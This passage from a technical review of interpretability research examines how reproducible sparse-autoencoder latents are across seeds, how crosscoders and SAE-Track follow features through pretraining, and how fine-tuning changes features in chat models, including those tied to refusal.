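| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
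| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Raising k improved reconstruction but made the latents less reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found the same effect, and they too found that dictionaries with an L1 penalty were more reproducible than TopK ones. The floor example suggests why the penalty helps. To reach the point, the east and north latents need a total strength of 4, while the diagonal pair needs 4.24. TopK does not account for this difference, whereas an L1 penalty favours whichever pair needs less strength on average. In GPT-2, the dictionary with the L1 penalty was more stable but explained about six percentage points less variance than a TopK dictionary of similar sparsity.

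Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of this drawback by pooling latents from several independently trained dictionaries, removing near-duplicates, and using the most reproducible ones to start a new dictionary. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary TopK dictionary. However, this method requires training several dictionaries first, and some of the selected latents became less reproducible during the final training.

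Part of the disagreement may come from the encoder. An ordinary encoder computes all latent strengths in a single step, which doesn't generally give the best strengths for the current decoder vectors. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) instead optimised the strengths separately for each input throughout training. Across four vision and language models, matched decoder vectors had an average cosine of 0.84 between seeds, about 18% higher than the average of six other methods. Compared with the best of those methods, the cosine was only 2% higher, though agreement in the latents' strengths was 13% higher. The extra optimisation makes training take more computation, and the researchers tested it only on fairly small models.

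### Why the figures are not comparable

Studies of the same network can report very different levels of agreement between seeds. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained TopK dictionaries on the same layer of Pythia-70M as the crowding study, also with three seeds. Fewer than 2% of their latents were shared, compared with up to 64% in the crowding study. They used a stricter matching rule, but this explains only part of the gap, because fewer than 10% of their latents had a decoder match above 0.7. Their dictionaries also had twice as many latents, which tends to reduce agreement. Neither study shows which differences in training mattered most.

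Some studies report an average similarity instead of a share of latents. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, pair the latents of two dictionaries one-to-one and report an average absolute cosine between decoder vectors of 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on Pythia-160M. This average doesn't determine how many latents pass a threshold such as 0.7. All would pass if every pair had a cosine of 0.80, but only 60% would pass if 60% of pairs matched perfectly and the rest had a cosine of 0.5.

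| Study | Network | Latents | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder match in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
| *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Decoder match in both other runs, k = 64 | 64% |
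| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | Encoder and decoder match, three seeds | Under 2% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average decoder cosine of matched pairs | 0.80 |

Whether a latent counts as "stable" also depends on how many other dictionaries it is compared with. A latent with a reappearance probability of 0.8 has an 80% chance of recurring in one other dictionary, a 64% chance of recurring in both of two others, and almost no chance of recurring in at least 95% of 95 others. It would therefore often count as stable in the crowding study but almost never in the large GPT-2 study.

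The proportion of shared latents also depends on which latents a study counts. When Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights, the proportion among latents still in use rose from under 2% to about 35%. But at k = 40 the penalty left only about 1,700 of the 16,384 latents in use, so the number of shared latents rose much less sharply than the proportion, from at most about 330 to about 600.

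The studies differ on which type of dictionary is most reproducible. Song and colleagues found the highest agreement for TopK and BatchTopK, while dictionaries with an L1 penalty were more reproducible in the GPT-2 results. In Song's experiments, dictionaries with an L1 penalty had more rarely active latents, which tended to match poorly and lowered the average. Song and colleagues also tuned each type of dictionary for consistency, but neither this tuning nor the rarely active latents fully explains the conflict.

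A comparison of checkpoints therefore needs a baseline measured with the same dictionary size, sparsity, data and matching rule, and a published figure is a poor substitute. Even that baseline may be too optimistic if all the runs receive the data in the same order, because a shared order probably makes latents easier to match, according to the crowding study. The runs shared an order in that study and in those by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues.

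### Should researchers prioritise consistency?

Song and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should treat consistency between runs as an essential test of a dictionary. If latents don't recur, other researchers can't replicate findings about them and must interpret the new latents after every training run. Researchers who remove a latent or use it to steer a model also assume that it represents something well defined. The paper therefore calls on researchers to report consistency routinely, alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

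The paper's case that consistency is achievable rests partly on a mathematical result. If no two combinations of k latents produce the same activation, and the data contain enough varied combinations, then any two TopK dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly must contain the same latents, except for their order and scaling. But real dictionaries don't reconstruct the data perfectly. The TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 with k = 64 left about 11% of the variance unexplained.

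Paulo and Belrose instead conclude from the disagreement between seeds that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. On this view, there may be several good ways to divide the activation space, and a dictionary need not be unique to be useful.

One of the artificial experiments by Song and colleagues supports part of this view. When they gave a dictionary 160 latents for 80 known features, its best-matching latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true features. Yet two such dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of only 0.77 with each other. Both had found the features but used their spare latents differently. Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that a dictionary has missed the network's features.

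High agreement between dictionaries doesn't prove that they have found the model's real features. Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between consistency and the recovery of known features, but only in artificial data made from a fixed list of directions. In one of their tests on Pythia-160M, removing their method's penalty on similar latents raised decoder agreement from 0.81 to 0.84, but the resulting dictionary contained about 3,200 duplicate latents, while the full method produced none. Choosing between the two dictionaries by consistency alone would have selected the worse one.

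How much consistency matters depends on the claim. Song and colleagues accept that latents from a single run are useful for exploration. A latent that never recurs could still work as a detector if it performs well on labelled inputs. The claim that a network gained a feature between two checkpoints needs more evidence. With only one dictionary per checkpoint, the seed could explain why a latent appears at the later checkpoint but not the earlier one. The seed is no longer a plausible explanation if the latent recurs in nearly every dictionary for the later checkpoint and in none for the earlier one, even if the dictionaries disagree about many other latents.

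## How features change during pretraining

Many latents fail to recur between separately trained dictionaries even when the network stays the same, so most researchers who follow features through pretraining link the dictionaries while training them. They either initialize each dictionary from the previous checkpoint's or train a single dictionary on all checkpoints at once. A latent then keeps its number across checkpoints, which makes it easy to follow but can also make it look more stable than it is.

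### Starting from the previous dictionary

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, introduced SAE-Track, which trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the first checkpoint and then initializes each later checkpoint's autoencoder from the previous one, through the end of pretraining. In an example with Pythia-410M, the first autoencoder needed 300 million training tokens, and most later ones needed only 15 million. The researchers follow each latent by reading the texts that activate it at each checkpoint and by comparing its decoder vectors.

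The method assumes that activations change little from one dictionary to the next. Xu and colleagues prove that one training step moves an activation by at most about ηLG, where η is the learning rate, G is the largest possible gradient, and L is a limit on how strongly the activation responds to changes in the weights. But most of Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and late in training the example used only every fifth one. The limit on how far an activation can move between two dictionaries is then 5,000 times larger, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a latent keeps its meaning.

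### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder reads the same text through every checkpoint. If xₜ is the activation at checkpoint t, the crosscoder computes

z = σ(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + c)

x̂ₜ = Dₜz + bₜ

where σ sets weak values to zero. Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix Eₜ and decoder matrix Dₜ, but all checkpoints share the list of latent strengths z. Training minimises

Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(zᵢ‖dᵢₜ‖)

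where dᵢₜ is the decoder vector of latent i at checkpoint t, and Ω is a function that grows with the latent's contribution. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector, called the decoder norm, because a crosscoder doesn't fix that length at 1.

The decoder norm can serve as a measure of how strongly a checkpoint represents a feature. Suppose a latent has strength 1 on some input, and one checkpoint represents the feature there with strength s. If Ω simply returns its input, a decoder vector of length n in the right direction costs

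(s − n)² + λn

For a feature of strength s, the best norm is s − λ/2, or 0 if s is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 1 gives a norm of 0.9, and a strength of 0.4 gives 0.3. At a checkpoint without the feature, any norm above zero only adds error and penalty. A very weak feature also gets a norm of zero, so a crosscoder may show a feature emerging later than it did.

Only the shape of a latent's norm curve is meaningful, because doubling the latent's strengths and halving all its decoder vectors changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. For the shape to be meaningful, the activations must also be on the same scale at every checkpoint. In one layer of Pythia-160M, the average length of the activations fell from 53 at step 10,000 to 25 at the end of training, which could halve a latent's decoder norm even if the feature kept its share of the activation.

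The two methods also represent changes in a feature differently. SAE-Track computes a latent's strengths separately at each checkpoint, so the inputs it responds to can change gradually. One latent responded at first to "firm" in any sense, but by the end only to "firm" meaning a company. In a crosscoder, a latent's strength on a given input is essentially the same at all checkpoints, although the latent can switch off at checkpoints where its contribution is small. Activation drift therefore tends to appear as one latent fading and another taking over, while directional drift appears as a rotation of the decoder vector.

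### What emerges, and when

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each. Some latents were already present in the randomly initialized network. Their norms dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly declined. Most other latents began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000 and peaked at various later times.

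SAE-Track gave similar results in five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Latents for single tokens, such as "century", existed from the start, as expected from the work on random networks. Latents for broader concepts, such as user authentication, formed later. To measure this, Xu and colleagues took the 25 inputs that most strongly activated a latent at the final checkpoint. At each checkpoint, they calculated how much more similar the model's activations were across these inputs than across random inputs. For most concepts this difference rose smoothly, whereas Ge and colleagues found both gradual and abrupt emergence. Part of the rise comes from the method itself, because Xu and colleagues chose inputs that all strongly activated the same latent at the final checkpoint.

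Before step 1,000, the Pythia models mainly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. Their predictions soon matched these statistics, and the training loss approached the lowest value possible from the statistics alone. Ge and colleagues also applied the capacity formula, Cᵢ, to the decoder vectors at each checkpoint. Total capacity fell until around step 1,000 and then rose, eventually reaching about 70% of the layer's dimensions in Pythia-160M. Ge and colleagues suggest that the network compresses its initial features to make room for new ones.

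This is some of the most direct evidence that features compete for dimensions in a real language model. However, the total percentage depends on the dictionary. The crosscoder for Pythia-6.9B had a third as many latents and gave a lower percentage. The trend was the same in both models, and it is more reliable than the percentage because each crosscoder uses the same latents at every checkpoint.

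More complex features tended to peak later, but the relationship was modest. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated 100 emergent latents for complexity, the ratings had a correlation of 0.309 with the time of the peak. The order was clearer for a few well-studied types in Pythia-6.9B. Latents that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that recognise a repeated sequence, and so help the model continue it, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

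Most emergent latents were present, with a decoder norm above 0.3, at more than 60% of the checkpoints. This standard is stricter than it sounds because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000. A latent absent from those 11 has to be present at at least 20 of the remaining 21 to pass 60%. One that first appears after step 10,000 can't exceed 38%, even if it never disappears.

Other latents may look short-lived because of the crosscoder itself. In the largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M, three latents responded to long passages of repeated text, each during a different stretch of training. Almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one of these latents. Larger crosscoders divided the same period among more latents. Ge and colleagues compare this division to feature splitting and report that it occurred mostly among very active latents. Counting births and deaths would give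 three features here, although the network may have had only one, which came to respond to slightly different inputs.

### Directions change more than meanings

In the crosscoders, most decoder vectors turned abruptly by nearly 90 degrees around step 1,000. They then rotated more slowly, and their final directions were still notably similar to those just after the turn. The turn may have been less sudden than it looks, since Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000.

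SAE-Track also found that directions changed most in an early phase and settled late. Many latents kept changing direction after the texts that activated them had stopped changing. A label found partway through training can therefore remain correct even after the latent's direction has changed.

Both methods link their dictionaries, whereas Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained a separate TopK dictionary for each of seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They paired latents from neighbouring checkpoints if their activity on the same text had a correlation of at least 0.5. About 50 latents in each model remained stable across at least four of the six checkpoints after the start of training.

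At step 1,000, the activity of these persistent latents already resembled their activity at the end of training, but their decoder vectors had almost no similarity to the final ones. When the researchers put the decoder vectors from step 1,000 into the final dictionaries, the loss rose by 0.96 in Pythia-160M. Removing the latents altogether raised it by about as much (0.90), so the old directions were of no use to the final network.

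The latents' activity was stable early in training partly because the researchers chose latents whose activity matched across checkpoints. They did not use direction to choose the latents, so the evidence for directional drift is stronger. Poorly trained dictionaries could also produce dissimilar decoder vectors, but that wouldn't explain why the vectors grew steadily more similar to their final directions at later checkpoints.

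Broadly active latents lasted much longer than narrow ones. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter of latents at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. The network may have kept more of its narrow features than this figure suggests, because a latent counted as surviving only if it had a match at each of five transitions between checkpoints. Even if the network had not changed at all, only 0.6% of narrow latents would have survived if each new dictionary had a 36% chance of recovering one.

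A recovery rate that low is plausible because the researchers trained each dictionary on at most a few hundred thousand tokens, and the BatchTopK dictionaries of Ghosh and colleagues were barely reproducible even with far more data. Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with other seeds and found that the number of persistent latents varied by at most 12%, but similar counts don't show that the same latents recurred.

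### A late change that the loss does not reveal

In one case, Stecher and colleagues showed that the network itself had changed. The number of active latents in the last layer of Pythia-160M fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000. Training the final checkpoint's dictionary on ten times as much data only raised the number from 37 to 38.

Measurements that didn't involve a dictionary confirmed the change. The average length of the layer's activations rose from 62 to 99 over the same period, while the largest single value fell from 108 to 15. Activity also became concentrated in far fewer directions. The network's loss decreased throughout, so a researcher relying on the loss would have had no reason to recheck the labels. The last measured layer of Pythia-410M showed no such collapse, which suggests that it doesn't happen in pretraining generally.

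### The same behaviour from different features

A network can keep a behaviour while the features behind it change. Ge and colleagues studied sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", in which the verb must agree with "teachers" and not with the nearer noun. For comparison, they used the same sentence with "teacher" and estimated each latent's contribution as

(strength with "teachers" − strength with "teacher") × ∂m/∂z

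where m is the amount by which the correct verb outscores the wrong one, and ∂m/∂z is how strongly m reacts to the latent. Because the reaction isn't constant, they averaged it over ten points between the two sentences.

In Pythia-160M, latents for plural nouns emerged first. Later latents marked phrases such as "near the desk" or the ends of such phrases. Each of three of these later latents was the largest contributor at some checkpoints, so an explanation based on the largest contributor at one checkpoint would have been wrong at another, even though the network still produced the right verb. Removing the few dozen latents with the highest estimated importance was enough to disrupt the task, so the estimates had identified latents that mattered.

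It's less clear how much the mechanism changed. Two of the three latents detect the end of the phrase, one more accurately than the other. They could be successive versions of one feature that the crosscoder divided between two latents, as in the example of repeated text.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found a broader change in Pythia-1B. The model's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from about 50% (chance) after 128 million tokens to over 90% after 4 billion, 1.4% of the way through training, and then levelled off. They trained a crosscoder on the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens and calculated how each latent's effect on the task was divided among the three.

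Many of the most important latents affected the task at both 4 and 286 billion tokens, but others mattered at only one checkpoint. For example, a latent for regular plural nouns had 99% of its effect at 4 billion tokens, and one for prepositions had 99% at 286 billion. Early latents often responded to particular word endings, such as "-ans" or "-ists", while later ones responded to grammatical categories. A similar shift occurred in OLMo-1B, where accuracy mostly levelled off at 33 billion tokens but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion.

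This work also tested whether a latent's decoder norm indicates its importance. When important latents were removed from two checkpoints of Pythia-1B, the relative damage had an average correlation of 0.79 with the relative decoder norms and 0.95 with the relative effects the researchers had estimated. The estimates had an advantage because they were designed to predict this damage. Still, a decoder norm measures how strongly a feature is present, which may differ from how much the network uses it.

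A network can also represent a property before its output shows it. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, examined how a model's output vectors develop during pretraining. If h is the model's last activation and w a token's output vector, the token's score is h·w, and between two checkpoints it changes by

Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

The score can therefore change because the activation changes, the output vector changes, or both. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" rather than "are". Combining the same activation with the final checkpoint's output vectors gives "are" the higher score. Probes confirmed that the activations of Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B contained information about whether the subject was singular or plural before the models' own output vectors expressed it.

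To test what caused the gap, the researchers trained small models that differed only in the learning rate of the output vectors. A higher rate closed the gap sooner and hardly affected the final loss. They trained each model only once, but the result suggests that the first correct answer is an unreliable sign of when a feature formed, especially early in training.

### How much stability the methods build in

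All three ways of linking latents favour some kind of stability.

| Study | How it links latents | What the link favours |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Each dictionary starts from the previous one | Similar directions and similar activating inputs |
| Ge and colleagues | All checkpoints share latent strengths and start with the same decoder vectors | Similar activating inputs and, to a lesser extent, similar directions |
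| Stecher and colleagues | Latents from separate dictionaries match if their activity correlates | Similar activating inputs |

All three studies found that many latents remain active on similar inputs for most of training, but each study's method makes this result more likely. They also found that directions change greatly, even though no method makes this result more likely and two make it less likely. The early change in direction is therefore their best-supported finding.

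Ge and colleagues compared their crosscoders with separate sparse autoencoders trained on each checkpoint. The crosscoders reconstructed the activations about as well, with a similar number of active latents, so sharing latents across checkpoints lost little accuracy. But similar reconstruction doesn't show that the separate autoencoders found the same features.

The second check used a probe trained at each checkpoint to predict from its activations whether a given latent was active. The probe's error had an average correlation of −0.867 with the decoder norm, so checkpoints with a larger norm contained the information more clearly. However, the crosscoder computed each latent's activity from all 32 checkpoints combined, so the labels used for early checkpoints could reflect a property that becomes distinct only late in training. A low probe error at an early checkpoint therefore doesn't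 show that the network already represented that property as a unit.

For SAE-Track, Xu and colleagues trained an ordinary dictionary on the final checkpoint and found that its reconstruction error and sparsity were similar to those of the dictionary trained through all the earlier checkpoints. Like the first crosscoder check, this compares overall quality, not individual latents. They also ran the procedure backwards, starting from the final checkpoint. Features formed and turned in much the same way, so the results don't depend on early latents filling the dictionary before later features appear. But in both directions, each dictionary starts from the latents of a neighbouring checkpoint's dictionary, so the test can't show how much of the latents' stability comes from that starting point.

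Inheritance can also exaggerate drift. Each new dictionary is trained further, which could turn its decoder vectors slightly even if the network did not change. Training the dictionary for another 15 million tokens on the same checkpoint would show how much the vectors turn from further training alone. Without this control, the large early turns are stronger evidence of drift than the small later ones.

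Xu and colleagues acknowledge that SAE-Track can't follow every initial feature. Some merge with others or change meaning between widely spaced checkpoints. In one small GPT-2 model, nearly all activations briefly pointed in the same direction early in training, which disrupted the tracking. The researchers describe the method as a tool for studying general patterns, and it is less suited to confirming that a particular latent still means the same thing.

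### Evidence from larger models

Few large models have public intermediate checkpoints. Xu and colleagues surveyed open models and found that for Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3, only the final weights were public. A crosscoder also needs activations and decoder vectors for every checkpoint, so it takes more compute and memory as checkpoints are added. The largest model in the crosscoder studies of activations described here is Pythia-6.9B.

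He and colleagues reduced this cost by training a crosscoder on the output vectors themselves, which requires only the saved weights. They used 32 checkpoints from each of three Pythia models and from OLMo-2-7B, which differs in design, tokenizer and training recipe. In all four models, the output vectors reorganised most within the first few percent of training. In the Pythia models, this happened between about steps 500 and 1,600, close to the turning point that Ge and colleagues found in the middle layers. During the same period, simple probes began to find word categories, such as nouns for animals, in Pythia's output vectors. These probes didn't use the crosscoder, so the evidence for this timing doesn't come only from shared latents.

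Other parts of OLMo-2-7B settled much later. *Supernodes and Halos* (2026) estimated how much each neuron in the feed-forward layers affected the loss. In the final model, the top 1% of these neurons accounted for a median of 72% of a layer's total estimated effect. This concentration developed over ten checkpoints between about 1 billion and 4 trillion tokens, and the neurons in the top group kept changing until fairly late. This can be consistent with the early stability that Stecher and colleagues found in smaller models, because a feature can stay active on the same inputs while the neurons that represent it change. Testing that explanation would require tracking features and neurons through the same training run.

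## How fine-tuning changes the use of features

A chat model refuses some requests that its base model, the network before fine-tuning, would have continued as text. Fine-tuning may have created a new feature that leads to refusal, or it may have made an existing feature active on new inputs, a change called activation drift. Researchers disagree about which happens more often. If fine-tuning mostly adds features, existing labels for the base model's features stay correct but no longer cover everything, whereas if it mostly causes activation drift, those labels describe the wrong inputs.

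### Reading a chat model with its base model's dictionary

A simple test is to reconstruct the chat model's activations with a dictionary trained on the base model. If the chat model represented many properties along new directions, the reconstruction should be poor.

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used this test to provide the first evidence for reuse. They found that base dictionaries for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B preserved the chat models' predictions about as well as dictionaries trained on the chat models themselves, and concluded that the two versions of each model have very similar activations. However, the method failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during fine-tuning, and on the fewer than 1% of activations that were extremely large, many of them on the first token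 of a text.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, repeated the test on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths each, using dictionaries trained on the base models with web text. Switching from web text to chat conversations raised the share of unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3. Most of the 7 to 8 points lost in the transfer therefore came from the change of text. The Qwen models lost very little, which the researchers attribute to the many conversations in Qwen's pretraining data. Overall, the old dictionaries did about 9 points worse than new ones trained on the chat models' activations on conversations.

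### Good reconstruction with different latents

Galichin and colleagues argue that similar activations can't fully explain this success. They ran each base model and its chat version on the same web text and kept only the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. These made up roughly 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. For these tokens they computed two measures. The explained ratio is

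‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

where x̂_chat is the base dictionary's reconstruction of the chat activation, and both squared distances are averages over tokens. A value below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base model's own activation is. The intersection ratio is

(latents active in both models) / (latents active in at least one)

The explained ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and the intersection ratio from 0.1 to 0.5. Each dictionary has 100 active latents per token, so the two models share about 18 of the 100 at an intersection ratio of 0.1 and about 67 at 0.5.

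The old dictionary still reconstructs the chat model's activations well, which it would not do if the overlap were low because it activated irrelevant latents. Galichin and colleagues therefore conclude that the chat model still uses the base model's directions but combines them differently on a given token. They call this "feature drift", which corresponds to activation drift in this report.

A good explained ratio doesn't rule out new directions, however. Suppose the two activations have length 1 and a cosine of 0.9, so their squared distance is 0.2. Suppose also that fine-tuning has added a new direction, which accounts for a quarter of that squared distance, or 0.05. If the dictionary misses this direction completely but reconstructs everything else perfectly, the explained ratio is 0.25, which is still better than any value in the reported range.

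The intersection ratio has a different problem, because a tiny change in an activation can make the dictionary switch between similar latents. For example, two latents might be 20 degrees apart in a dictionary that allows only one active latent. An activation between them that is 9 degrees from the first latent activates the first, and one that is 11 degrees from the first activates the second. The two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.999, but their intersection ratio is zero.

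In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) found that fine-tuning can change a model's latents much more than its activations. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and analyzed each resulting model with the same public dictionaries. After training on a logical inference task, activations in a late layer still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals, while the latents' strengths had a similarity of only 0.56. Chopra correctly argues that any difference in the latents must come from the network because the dictionary is fixed, but this doesn't show how important the difference is.

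The gap could arise because the latents overstate a small change, as in the 20-degree example, or because the cosine understates a large one. Suppose two activations share a component of length 5 and each has its own component of length 1, with all three components at right angles. Their cosine is 25/26, or 0.96. If the shared component is the same on every token, the dictionary subtracts it as a constant. The two activations may then have no active latents in common, which would reflect the difference between them more accurately than the high cosine does.

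A researcher could separate these cases by treating latents with similar decoder vectors as the same latent, or by measuring how much the overlap falls when the base model's activations shift by the same distance in a random direction. Galichin and colleagues report neither, so some of the low overlap they found may come from interchangeable latents. Such latents are less likely to explain all of it, because the activations on the tokens the team selected differ by at least 26 degrees.

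### The case of refusal

Refusal allows a more specific test because earlier work found a single direction that largely controls it. Researchers compute this direction by subtracting the chat model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, both measured just before the response begins. Galichin and colleagues tried to rebuild the direction for Gemma 2 2B from latents of the base dictionary. They selected the latents that were more active on harmful than on harmless requests, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's.

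The direction built from 64 latents selected from the chat model had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true direction, compared with 0.34 for the 64 selected from the base model. Only five latents appeared in both selections. In causal tests, the direction built from the chat model's latents also influenced whether the chat model refused much more strongly. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning taught existing features to respond to harmful requests.

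The direction rebuilt from the 64 latents has a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction. The square of 0.51 is 0.26, so about three quarters of the refusal direction's squared length lies outside what the latents could rebuild. They still did better than chance, since 64 random directions in a layer of 2,304 dimensions would reach a cosine of at most about 0.17 on average. The result shows that existing directions contribute to refusal, but the remainder could include a new direction.

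The small overlap is also hard to interpret. Two random selections of 64 latents from a dictionary of 65,536 would usually share none, so five is far more than expected by chance. The other 59 in each selection may include near-duplicates that represent similar things. The chat model's prompts also ended with the markers of its chat format, while the base model's ended with a line break, so some latents may have entered only one selection because of the format. Running both models on identically formatted prompts would help to test this.

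The dictionary may also explain the missing three quarters. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) compared dictionaries trained on different text for a small Qwen model. A single latent from a dictionary trained on conversations reconstructed the refusal direction at least as well as 32 latents from a dictionary trained on web text. A dictionary trained on the *base* model's activations on conversations also did better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text. Harmful requests are rare in web text, so a latent for them would improve the dictionary little. The researchers trained only one dictionary for each combination of model and text, but the result suggests caution about Galichin and colleagues' base dictionaries, which were also trained on web text. The base model may still have a direction that such a dictionary lacks.

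### Latents that look new

Other researchers have used crosscoders to compare base and chat models. If fine-tuning creates a feature, its latent's decoder vector should be long for the chat model and near zero for the base model. Crosscoders with an L1 penalty found thousands of these "chat-only" latents in Gemma 2 2B. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that most of them were products of the penalty. There are two ways the penalty can make a shared feature look new.

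The first is called complete shrinkage. As in the crosscoder for pretraining checkpoints, the penalty shortens every decoder vector and reduces the shortest ones to zero. With a penalty weight of 1, a feature of strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model gets decoder vectors of length 0.5 and 0. The feature then looks chat-only, although the base model represents it at 40% of the chat model's strength.

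In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared feature into two latents, one for each model. Suppose both models represent a feature along a direction of length 1, with strength 1. A single shared latent adds one unit of penalty for each model, or two in total. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that are active together reconstruct the same activations and also add two units. The loss is therefore the same whether the crosscoder learns one shared latent or two apparently exclusive ones. The researchers found such pairs, with decoder vectors pointing in exactly the same direction.

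To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. For a latent with strength f and chat decoder vector d, they find the number β that minimises

Σ ‖βfd − h‖²

where h is the base model's activation and the sum runs over many tokens. They do the same for the chat model and divide the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the latent explains almost nothing in the base model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both.

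They then repeat the calculation on two parts of the activation, the crosscoder's reconstruction and the error it leaves. If shrinkage has occurred, the missing feature shows up in the error. In the example above, the base model's error contains the full 0.4 and the chat model's contains 0.5, which gives a ratio of 0.8. If decoupling has occurred, the feature shows up in the base model's reconstruction, where other latents have captured it.

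Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK removed most of the false chat-only latents. BatchTopK doesn't penalise the length of decoder vectors, so it doesn't push weak ones to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because it limits how many latents can be active, and two separate latents use up more of that limit than one shared latent. Most chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the Latent Scaling tests. When equal numbers of candidates from the two crosscoders were compared, the BatchTopK set contained more genuine chat-only latents at every threshold.

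The remaining latents are easy to interpret. Some respond to false statements by the user or to personal questions about the model, and several respond to different reasons for refusing. They also affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues added chat latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half of the candidates closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 6% for the less specific half.

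About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Pretraining provides little signal about what those markers mean, so fine-tuning plausibly adds something there, though it's harder to establish whether it adds new directions.

### Each method favours one answer

Minder et al. and Galichin et al. both studied Gemma 2 2B and its chat version at nearby layers, and both found latents related to refusal. These latents look specific to the chat model in one study and like old latents with a new use in the other, but the two findings don't necessarily contradict each other.

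A crosscoder computes one activation strength per latent and uses it for both models. Suppose a base model has a feature for legal and medical disclaimers, and fine-tuning makes the same direction active on harmful requests as well. One shared latent can cover the disclaimers. But on harmful requests the feature is active only in the chat model, which the shared latent can't represent, so the crosscoder needs another latent with a base decoder vector of length zero. That latent will look chat-only even though the base model already used its direction for disclaimers.

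Latent Scaling doesn't catch this, because it looks for the direction in the base model only on inputs where the latent is active, and in the example the base model uses the direction on other inputs. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new latent from an old one whose activation pattern has shifted.

A dictionary trained on the base model has the opposite bias. It can describe the chat model's activations only in terms of latents learned from the base model, so any change it captures looks like reuse of those latents, and a new direction ends up in the reconstruction error.

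| Change during fine-tuning | What a base dictionary shows | What a crosscoder shows |
|---|---|---|
| An old direction becomes active on new inputs | An old latent active on new inputs | A chat-only latent with an old direction |
| A new direction appears | A larger error or a mixture of old latents | A chat-only latent with a new direction |
| Later layers use an old direction differently | No change | No change |

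A researcher may be able to tell the first two cases in the table apart by checking whether the chat decoder vector of a chat-only crosscoder latent closely matches a direction that the base model uses on other inputs. A close match suggests activation drift. Finding no match is weaker evidence for a new feature, because fine-tuning may have rotated an existing direction or the base dictionary may have missed it.

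Crosscoders can also miss new features. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) explain in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that a shared latent reduces the error for two models at once, so a feature found in only one model has to be unusually important for the crosscoder to learn it. Two recent designs reserve latents for differences between models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) fixes some decoder vectors at exactly zero for one of the models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) has a similar purpose but is designed for narrow fine-tuning, and its explained variance is typically within one or two percentage points of that of standard crosscoders. Fixing the vectors at zero creates exclusive latents even if the network has no new features, so the latents still need testing.

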